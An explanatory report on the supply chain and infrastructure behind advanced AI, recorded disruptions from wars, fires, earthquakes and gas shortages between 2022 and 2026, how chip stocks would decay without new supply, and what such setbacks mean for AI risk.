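# Accidental infrastructure collapse as a setback to AI capability, and its meaning for AI risk

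## What advanced AI depends on, and what it would mean to lose it

Advanced AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialised chips in large data centres. Few companies can make the chips, new chip factories take years to build, and a single AI developer's data centres can draw as much electricity as a large city. A war, a natural disaster or a breakdown of social order could take away some or all of this equipment without anyone intending to limit AI. How far would this set AI back, and for how long? And since many researchers think advanced AI could itself cause a catastrophe, would people be safer afterwards?

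An accidental setback is a loss of AI capability through an event that nobody brought about in order to limit AI. This stretches the word "accidental" a little, since it includes wars and social breakdown. A deliberate shutdown is a chosen halt to advanced AI development or operation, by agreement, law or force. The voluntary kind is under discussion, and in October 2026 The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) mentioned calls for the leading US laboratories to slow down on purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's most threatening AI project, by means ranging from covert operations to physical attack. Such an attack would be a deliberate shutdown, but a war over territory that happened to black out the same facility would be an accidental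 setback, even if it did the same damage.

### The chain of dependence

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI, measures their output in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By that measure, Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the AI compute (processing capacity for training and running AI models) shipped in the last quarter of 2025, or 2.96 million H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google followed with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei each supplied fewer than 230,000. A chip design consists of files and its engineers' knowledge, so it could survive the loss of any one building.

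Chipmakers use light to print a chip's design onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use it. ASML's *Strategic report* puts its workforce at more than 44,000 and its suppliers at 5,100, while ASML's *Financial performance* lists only 48 EUV systems among its sales for 2025. No other link in the supply chain depends so completely on one firm. If ASML were lost, chipmakers would still have the equipment they already owned, and about 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. They can also produce some fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes more steps and makes the process harder to control.

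The machines are in fabs, the factories that make computer chips. A fab coats, exposes and etches each wafer many times, layer by layer, and ASML says it can take up to six months to turn a wafer into finished chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, held a record 72.5% of this contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's total share at more than 78%, though he is the island's representative in Singapore and has an interest in its importance. Both figures cover all kinds of chips, including the cheap ones in cars and household appliances. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced chips, the kind that matter for AI, at about 90%.

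A disaster would not remove the causes of this concentration. An older essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, traced it to cost and experience. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2012 the estimate for one TSMC plant exceeded $9 billion. Twenty manufacturers worked at an early-2000s level of precision, but only five worked at the leading edge of 2012. Firms that make more chips also learn to make them better and more cheaply, which drives out small producers. TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026), which adds that new capacity takes years to build. Some of that expansion is in Arizona, so production may slowly become less geographically concentrated even as TSMC's share rises. One or two firms would probably dominate a rebuilt industry again.

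An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research (2026) (the shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so the market has become a little less concentrated.

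Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC essentially controls this step as well, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The four big US designers of AI chips took most of the world's packaging capacity in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share at 80–85% late in the year, and Epoch AI's other estimate is over 90% for the whole year. They took only 11 or 12% of advanced logic wafers, with the rest going to phones, PCs and networking equipment.

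That asymmetry matters for a partial loss. If half the world's advanced wafer production disappeared, AI companies could in principle outbid phone makers for much of what remained. If half the packaging capacity disappeared, there would be hardly anyone to outbid, and AI chip output would fall by something like half. (In practice one event might well hit both, since TSMC does both. And the cushion is getting thinner as the newest AI chips move to the most advanced processes.)

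Finished chips go into data centres, which supply networking, storage, power and cooling. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from such companies. Developers differ a lot in how widely their chips are spread geographically. At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had most of its chips in two facilities in one city (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026), while Anthropic rented from several providers.

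Advanced AI runs on electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the AI chips in its database would draw more than 10 gigawatts in total, not counting servers and buildings. A working data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the full figure is about 20 gigawatts. OpenAI accounted for 1.9 gigawatts of this at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Chips turn nearly all of the power they use into heat, so a data centre has to shut down if its cooling fails, even if it still has electricity.

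The software is the least concentrated link. A trained model consists of its weights, which are a file of learned numbers, and the code that runs it. Anyone who has the file can copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a danger because a stolen copy works as well as the original, but it also makes recovery from a disaster easier. Some developers publish their weights, and users in many countries keep copies. The most capable models are mostly private, so their survival depends on how many places the owner stores them in.

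The last dependency is people. Much of the skill of fab engineers and lithography technicians is tacit, meaning that they learn it through practice and documents do not fully convey it. Head counts such as ASML's include everyone from accountants to optical physicists, and they do not show how many specialists a company could lose before its machines stopped working.

### Stock and flow, training and running

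Compute consists of a stock, the chips already installed, and a flow, the new chips made each year. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take time to install. The stock had tripled in a year. Voronoi's figures imply that about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the final quarter alone, more than a fifth of the 20 million. The flow has kept growing since. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the summer of 2026, up 117% in a year, according to ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’*.

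If the advanced fabs stopped tomorrow and nothing else did, AI services would carry on. The supply of compute would even grow for a time, as chips already in production were finished and installed. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic part of a chip about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and installation can add another quarter. Running compute might therefore rise for half a year, provided packaging continued, then level off and shrink only as chips wore out.

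If the fabs survive but the electricity fails, AI use stops at once wherever there is no backup supply. The ability to make more chips is intact, and when the power returns, the same chips run the same models. Destruction of data centres falls between losing the fabs and losing power. Use stops, and it resumes only as fast as builders can put up new halls and new chips can fill them. At the production rate of late 2025, new chips would have replaced the entire running stock in about a year, but only if the whole supply chain was unharmed.

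The distinction between stock and flow also applies further up the supply chain. Chipmakers have a stock of lithography machines, and ASML supplies new ones. If ASML vanished, fabs would keep producing chips for as long as they could maintain their existing machines. A loss near the start of the chain takes longer to affect users and usually takes longer to repair.

Training a leading model, the computation that produces its weights, ties together many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model, or inference, takes far less computation for each answer and can be done on scattered groups of chips. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). On those numbers, the company could have lost nearly half its chips and still served its roughly one billion users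 by giving up research and training. A firm that needs the revenue might make that choice, in which case progress would suffer well before service did.

Because computing capacity has grown so quickly, even a very large loss can amount to only a year or two of growth. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Losing 78% of its compute at the end of 2025 would have returned OpenAI to its level of one year earlier, and losing 94% would have returned it to its level of two years earlier. Its capability would have fallen less, because it would still have had its model weights and better methods. A laboratory with one million H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the stock sold by the end of 2025, could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A world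 that kept one AI chip in twenty could therefore still train models of that class, if the surviving chips had power and enough of them were in the same place.

Epoch AI's central estimates for the five best-equipped developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI judges to be less than half of the running total. The rest runs other workloads, such as social media recommendations. After a partial loss, developers or governments could redirect some of it to advanced AI.

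### Three depths of setback

The depth of a setback depends on which of these links are lost. The boundaries between the three levels below are rough, and the same kind of event could cause any of them. A war might black out a few data centres for a month, end chip production in a whole region, or bring down the industrial economies that make chips possible.

| Depth | What is lost | What survives | What people must rebuild |
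|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption (weeks or months) | AI services, through loss of power, networks or some data centres | Most chips, the fabs, weights, skilled staff | Power supply, connections, damaged sites |
| Supply setback (years) | Production of new advanced chips | Many installed chips, weights, methods, most skilled staff | Fabs, their machines, or the supply of a critical part |
| Collapse (decades or longer) | The chip industry and the skills behind it | Documents, some hardware, perhaps stored weights | Basic industry first, then chipmaking, then the skills of both |

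In each case, recovery takes as long as the slowest missing part, provided people can restore all the parts at the same time. If part *i* takes time *t*ᵢ, the recovery time is *T* = max(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). For example, if power returns in a month, memory production in a year and logic fabs in five years, new AI chips are five years away. When one part has to wait for another, their times add up. A new fab that needs new EUV machines has to wait for ASML to build them, and ASML has to wait for its own suppliers.

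The industry has already gone through a mild version of this without any disaster. Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI uses, and memory then became the constraint. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and the supply of advanced logic chips to tighten over the next few years. Packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years with every supplier intact and plenty of money, advantages that a damaged industry would not have.

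Substitutes weaken the rule, because a component counts as missing only if nothing else can do its job at an acceptable cost. Older chips, older lithography machines or compute diverted from other uses may sometimes be good enough, depending on whether the aim is to keep existing models running or to train better ones.

### What a setback could do to the risk

The gravest harm people fear from AI is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A setback might only delay the arrival of AI that could cause one. Whether a delay helps depends on what happens in the meantime. Researchers might use the time to make AI safer. But they might also improve their methods while chips are scarce, creating a compute overhang, in which capability jumps once chips are plentiful again.

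A setback might instead leave AI at a plateau, a lasting state in which it never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. A plateau is much harder to cause, because the event would have to remove the means of building advanced AI and also indefinitely prevent anyone from rebuilding them. An interruption or a supply setback could hardly do this, because the knowledge, the people and the commercial motive would remain.

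After a collapse, a later generation could also develop advanced AI anew, and rerun risk is the risk of existential catastrophe when it does. If the first development of advanced AI carries a probability *r*₁ of such a catastrophe, and a society that has come through it safely then collapses and repeats the process at a risk of *r*₂, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂). As an illustration, two risks of 10% make 19%. If the collapse comes before anyone has built AI that dangerous, there is no first risk to add, and the important question is whether *r*₂ would be higher or lower than *r*₁ would have been.

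## Recorded disruptions of data centres and chip supply

Between 2022 and 2026, two wars, a battery fire, a hurricane and several earthquakes each knocked out some part of the data centres or chip supply chain that AI depends on. None of them was meant to limit AI. There is no sign that any of them slowed work on the most capable models, although nobody seems to have measured this directly. They are mainly useful for showing how fast people repaired or replaced what they had lost, and what they could not get back.

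| Event | Loss | Recovery | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes on Amazon's cloud sites, UAE and Bahrain (from March 2026) | Cloud services in two regions | Unfinished after seven months | Data held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone |
| Drone strikes on Yandex, Russia (October 2026) | Two data centres and part of another; three AI supercomputers offline | Key services in two weeks, whole cloud platform in six | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |
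| Fire at a government data centre, South Korea (September 2025) | 709 government systems | Most within about six weeks | 858 terabytes of civil servants' files |
| Taiwan earthquakes (April 2024, January 2025) | Part-finished wafers, some production time | Hours to days for most machines | The ruined wafers |
| Hurricane Helene, US (September 2024) | Most of the world's purest quartz | Weeks | Little or nothing |
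| Invasion of Ukraine (2022) | About half of chip-grade neon | Months, mostly through other suppliers | Probably one of two plants |
| Gulf war (from March 2026) | About 30% of the world's helium | Other suppliers within months; Qatar's plant perhaps five years | Not yet clear |

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran began striking Gulf states in early March 2026, in retaliation for a US and Israeli military campaign. Its targets included data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes a 3 March statement in which AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Fires broke out, the authorities cut the power to one burning site, and water from the fire-fighting caused further damage.

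Very little hardware needs to break for a data centre to stop. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) describes an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, on the damage from an Iranian drone strike. In the worst-hit Dubai building, 14 racks of servers were out of operation, the strike had affected five more, and the cooling had failed. If all 19 had been Nvidia's standard AI racks, with 72 chips each, their computing power would have equalled that of a few thousand H100s, compared with the equivalent of 12 to 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025. Yet nearly 60 AWS services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, because servers that the drones had missed also needed power, cooling and a network.

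AWS plans for the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, physically separate clusters of one or more data centres, so that one zone can take over from another. But the zones of a region typically lie within about 100 kilometres of each other, so this works well against a local fire or a failed generator but much less well against a military campaign. More drones reached Bahrain on 24 March, while repairs were under way, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reports that AWS later conceded that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

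At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several more months. The affected sites were still offline in mid-September (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). AWS could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones, or only in the Bahrain region (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Work on the other two UAE zones continued, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Attacks have continued, and in November US forces said they had shot down two more drones heading for Bahrain (The New Arab, *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*).

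AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight and announced a full recovery the next day.

These cloud sites served banks, shops and other businesses in the region, and no leading AI developer has reported training its models there. The strikes had little effect on Amazon as a whole. AWS revenue reached a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion over the year, mostly on new infrastructure.

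Any longer-term effect will come through investment. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that by late October builders had continued work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf without broad stoppages. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a campus that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate, remained on schedule for the end of the year. Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of Gulf investment up to 2030, although only $2 billion of it was new. But insurance costs had risen sharply, and several international developers had told Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, that their boards were more cautious about adding to their commitments.

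The UAE is also considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country instead of building it on one site in Abu Dhabi. The campus would draw about a quarter as much power as all the world's AI chips did at the end of 2025. If it is ever finished on one site, a successful attack on it would affect AI far more than the loss of 19 racks in Dubai.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, so the strikes count as an accidental setback to AI. Future strikes might be harder to classify, because in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone in the region who gives money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

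### Yandex's data centres in Russia

Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in Sasovo on 8 October 2026, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely and Kaluga lost several modules, out of five or six Yandex data centres in total (reports differ). President Zelensky described the Kaluga strike as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

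Payments, taxis and food deliveries faltered, as did the websites and apps of many companies that use Yandex's cloud. Yandex could probably have absorbed a smaller loss. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports that a source who knows the company's systems told the news site The Bell that losing one data centre need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems and losing three could endanger core services. Each further loss does more damage because the surviving sites have limited spare capacity.

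Of the recorded cases, this one involves AI most directly, because the data centres in Sasovo and Vladimir housed the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its language models. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, which concluded that the attacks had set Russian AI back by years. According to the investigation, the data centres cooled their servers with outside air, which carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take half a year, and replacing damaged Nvidia A100 chips could take years because of sanctions.

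Yandex gave a different account. On 26 October it said that all three machines were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer locations and that they would resume training models once back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). It gave no date for their return. Neither account has independent confirmation, and a Ukrainian outlet and a Russian company with nervous shareholders each have a reason to prefer their own. Even if Yandex is right, the two machines at Sasovo had been idle for at least 18 days by then.

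The loss of the Vladimir machine would have been negligible for the world's leading AI developers. The machine ranked 134th in the world, with a capacity of 20.64 petaflops, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). That is roughly a thousand A100 chips, or a few hundred H100-equivalents, whereas OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The loss was serious for Yandex because sanctions already made it hard to upgrade.

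Ordinary services came back much faster than in the Gulf. Yandex's engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026) reports that key services were running again by 23 October and that the company declared the emergency over from 19 November. Replacing the damaged equipment was likely to take about six months. Yandex may have been quicker than AWS because it had to rebuild enough capacity inside Russia to serve its customers, while AWS could send its customers to data centres in other countries.

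Yandex could not restore 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, perhaps 100,000 terabytes according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The equipment that held it was beyond repair, and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex's consumer storage service, Disk, kept copies of each file at different sites and could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible. By the end of November, users could again open 99.99% of the stored data, and Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

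### A fire in Daejeon

A battery fire did comparable damage in South Korea in peacetime. The National Information Resources Service runs much of the government's computing from a data centre in Daejeon. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery in the centre's backup power supply caught fire while workers were relocating the batteries. The fire and the emergency shutdown took 709 government systems out of service, including postal banking and digital identity cards, and the fire destroyed 96 of them. Officials restored more than nine-tenths of the 709 systems within about six weeks.

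G-Drive, an online store where civil servants kept their working files, could not be recovered. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy elsewhere because the service had considered it too large to back up. Size does not prevent AI developers from backing up their models. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, so more than 400 copies would fit in the space G-Drive needed.

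### Earthquakes, quartz and neon

The remaining cases concern the production of new chips. The first is the magnitude 7.2 earthquake that hit eastern Taiwan on 3 April 2024, the strongest there in 25 years. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs. The company said that within ten hours more than 70% of its tools were working again, and more than 80% of those in its newest fabs. The EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC put its losses at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million), mostly for wafers it had to scrap.

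A weaker earthquake on 21 January 2025, of magnitude 6.4, cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion, probably because it struck closer to the large fabs in Tainan. Each loss was still less than 1% of a quarter's revenue. A fab can restart its machines within days and still deliver some chips late, because a wafer can spend up to six months in production and a replacement has to start from the first step. Both earthquakes spared the buildings and the lithography machines, so they are weak evidence of how much an earthquake that damaged them would disrupt supply.

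Makers of chip wafers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, because impurities in the crucible would spoil the silicon. By common estimates, 70–90% of the world's purest natural quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the town and damaged its roads, railway and power lines. Both mining companies there, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work.

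Sibelco restarted production after about two weeks, and The Quartz Corp also resumed within weeks. The supply chain between the mines and the fabs held stocks of quartz, crucibles and finished wafers, and no large chipmaker reported a halt. Quartz supply is nearly as concentrated as the supply of EUV machines from ASML, but the storm mostly cut off access to the mines and left the mines and plants in fair condition. If the storm had ruined the purification plants, the stocks would have had to last far longer.

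Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 interrupted the supply of neon, the main gas in the lasers of deep ultraviolet lithography machines. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used. Both stopped within weeks, and prices soared. Chipmakers drew on their stocks, recycled gas and bought from other countries, especially China, and no leading fab had to close for lack of neon. Some companies had already looked for other suppliers after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and neon prices jumped.

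### Helium from Qatar

Helium also ran short in 2026. Iranian strikes in the first days of the Gulf war shut Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, which removed about 30% of the world's helium from the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and EUV machines, carry reactive chemicals and find leaks in vacuum chambers, and they have no good substitute for it.

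Helium prices rose by 40–100% in March, and some analysts expected Qatar to need around five years to regain its lost capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reports that about 200 specialised helium containers were stuck in the Strait of Hormuz and that moving them back into position could take months. The countries that make the most advanced chips were also the most exposed. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

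That increase came in the years after the neon shortage. The events of 2022 had prompted South Korea to look for more suppliers and to produce some gases at home, yet it still depended on one country for most of its helium, and Taiwan's dependence almost doubled. A supply scare does not reliably make an industry more robust, at least when its dominant supplier is also the convenient choice.

SK Hynix said in March that it had diversified its supply and held enough stock, and TSMC expected no notable impact. Both had an interest in reassuring their customers, but later events were consistent with their statements. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) used customs data to show that the United States had become the three countries' main source of helium and other noble gases by mid-July. TSMC later reported a record profit for the third quarter, and Nvidia's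 data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to the summer. Profit and revenue are imperfect measures of output, since prices rise in a shortage, but neither company could have grown this much if the leading fabs had stopped production.

However, the market had not returned to normal. On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply, which suggested that Beijing expected the trouble to last (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*). Chipmakers can outbid almost anyone for scarce helium, so some of the shortage would then fall on other users, such as hospitals with MRI scanners.

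### Stocks, substitutes, spare capacity and copies

The supply cases follow a simple rule. Suppose that the original supplier needs a time *r* to recover, that other suppliers need a time *s* to fill the gap, and that buyers' stocks can cover the shortfall for a time *b*. Production then stops for

*D* = max(0, min(*r*, *s*) − *b*).

Suppose Qatar takes 60 months to recover, other suppliers take four months to replace its lost output, and stocks cover those four months. Chip production then never stops, however long Qatar's repairs take. Without any other supplier, the same stocks would leave a gap of 56 months.

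Reserves also last longer when a shortage is partial. A reserve equal to one month of normal use covers the shortfall for more than three months if a fab loses 30% of its supply, but for only five weeks if it loses 88%. World helium output fell by less than a third, so the task was largely to redirect the remaining supply to Taiwan before reserves there ran out.

When a data centre fails, spare capacity elsewhere serves the same purpose as a substitute supplier. Careem found capacity in another AWS region overnight, but its workload was ordinary computing and a tiny fraction of what AWS runs. An AI developer that lost a site with hundreds of thousands of chips would have to look for capacity when other large sites were already in use. Later, on 2 November, President Putin ordered Russia's commercial data-centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for essential online services.

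Copies of data are far cheaper than spare capacity, but they help only if the same event cannot reach them. The founder of Pulse, a Russian dating app with 8,000 users, had a backup database in Yandex's cloud but could not reach it, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Russian military bloggers complained that Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law makes it difficult for companies such as Yandex to keep backups abroad. Ukraine has spread its copies more widely, and AWS holds more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian organisations, many of them government bodies.

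### Recovery without outside help

In all of these cases, most of the world was undamaged. American gas plants could sell helium to Taiwan, repair crews and generators could reach Spruce Pine, and AWS customers could move to another continent. Recovery was slower in the cases where outside help was harder to get. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made shipping heavy electrical and cooling equipment to the Gulf slower and more expensive, and new attacks interrupted the work. After seven months, one of the world's richest companies had not finished repairing a handful of buildings, even though it had enough money to do so.

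The wait would grow if many sites needed the same help at once. For example, if manufacturers of an essential part, such as large transformers, could equip ten data centres a year, the last of three centres needing replacements would wait less than four months, while the last of a hundred would wait ten years. No recorded event has caused losses on that scale, though a war over Taiwan or a worldwide failure of power grids might. Nor has any recorded event destroyed an advanced fab or a leading AI training site.

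The record is also too short to show that deeper setbacks are rare. There were interruptions and shortages from 2022 to 2026, but no supply setback, because none of these events stopped the production of advanced chips for years. If such setbacks occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in five years is e^(−5λ). This falls below 5% only if λ is greater than about 0.6, or more than one setback every two years. Five years without a setback therefore rule out only rates above that, and even twenty would be compatible with a rate of one a decade.

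## How long chips and stored models last without new supply

Suppose a supply setback stopped all new production of AI chips. Once the chips already in production had reached data centres, the number in use would fall as chips failed. The amount of AI still available one, five or twenty years later would depend on how fast the chips failed, whether people kept the power and cooling running, and whether they copied the model files to other storage before the drives holding them failed.

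### Failure rates in large clusters

Most published failure figures come from training runs, where operators count stoppages carefully because one fault can stop thousands of chips at once and waste expensive time. The best-known count is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained a model with 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights). Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives the cluster's size as 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stoppages, 47 were planned and 419 were unplanned, or about one unplanned stoppage every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of the unplanned stoppages to faulty GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing, and another 72 to the high-bandwidth memory beside them.

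If each of those 220 faults had killed a chip, the yearly loss would have been 220/16,384 × 365/54, or about 9%. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* arrives at the same figure. But a stoppage is only an interruption, and some of the chips behind it go back to work. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and automatic systems dealt with everything else. (Those systems may simply have set some bad servers aside, so this doesn't reveal how many chips ever worked again.)

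A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty processors and high-bandwidth memory caused 30% of them. With eight GPUs per server, these faults occurred at a rate of about 3% per chip per year, a third of the earlier rate. Meta credits part of the improvement to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", which works only while there are spare chips to replace them. For a job on 100,000 GPUs, the paper reports one failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as many failures per chip as in the smaller job. The chips were presumably no worse, so much of the failure count must come from the size of the job and its network.

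*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation at a smaller cluster, with 1,168 GPUs, at the University of Illinois. Many errors cleared after someone reset the GPU or rebooted its server, although one recovery took 23 hours. Servers were available 99.5% of the time. The whole system went down eight times because of network and file-system trouble, maintenance, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply, but never because of a GPU error.

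IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed vendor repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). At those rates, a cluster would lose 22–46% of its hardware in a year if nothing could be repaired. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a cluster in which failed hardware returns after three to five days, but says that equipment in high demand may take longer. If the supplier were gone, hardware that needed its repairs would be lost permanently.

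The closest thing to a count of permanent failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed in ways that often led staff to replace them. If these GPUs served for four years on average, that is about 5.5% a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Titan to support a much higher loss rate of 0.3 a year, roughly the inverse of an average life of 2.8 years before failure. At that rate, about 65% of the chips would have failed within three and a half years. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the chips that did fail, which would leave out the majority.

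Claims about how long AI chips last in commercial use vary widely. Tom's Hardware relays a statement by an unnamed Google architect, whose identity it could not verify, that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure technology at Google, says that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use (BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*). According to the software blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon Web Services said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029 (Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). Cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts, so they have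 an interest in claiming long lives. Still, Amazon's claim that it has never retired an A100 server seems unlikely to be invented, and it is hard to reconcile with a life of one to three years.

Owners also scrap chips that work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip becomes uneconomic when its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns, and newer chips make this happen sooner because they do more with the same power. If production stopped, old chips would be worth keeping until they broke, because no newer ones would arrive.

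### The survival curve

If every working chip has the same chance of failing for good in each short interval, the number left after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^(−λ*t*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and λ is the failure rate per year. Half the chips are gone after (ln 2)/λ years. The table uses two illustrative rates. The lower one treats every GPU and memory stoppage in Meta's 2024 count as a dead chip, and the higher one is close to the bottom of IBM's range with no repairs.

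| | λ = 9% a year | λ = 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Left after 1 year | 91% | 78% |
| Left after 5 years | 64% | 29% |
| Left after 20 years | 17% | 0.7% |
| Half gone after | 7.7 years | 2.8 years |

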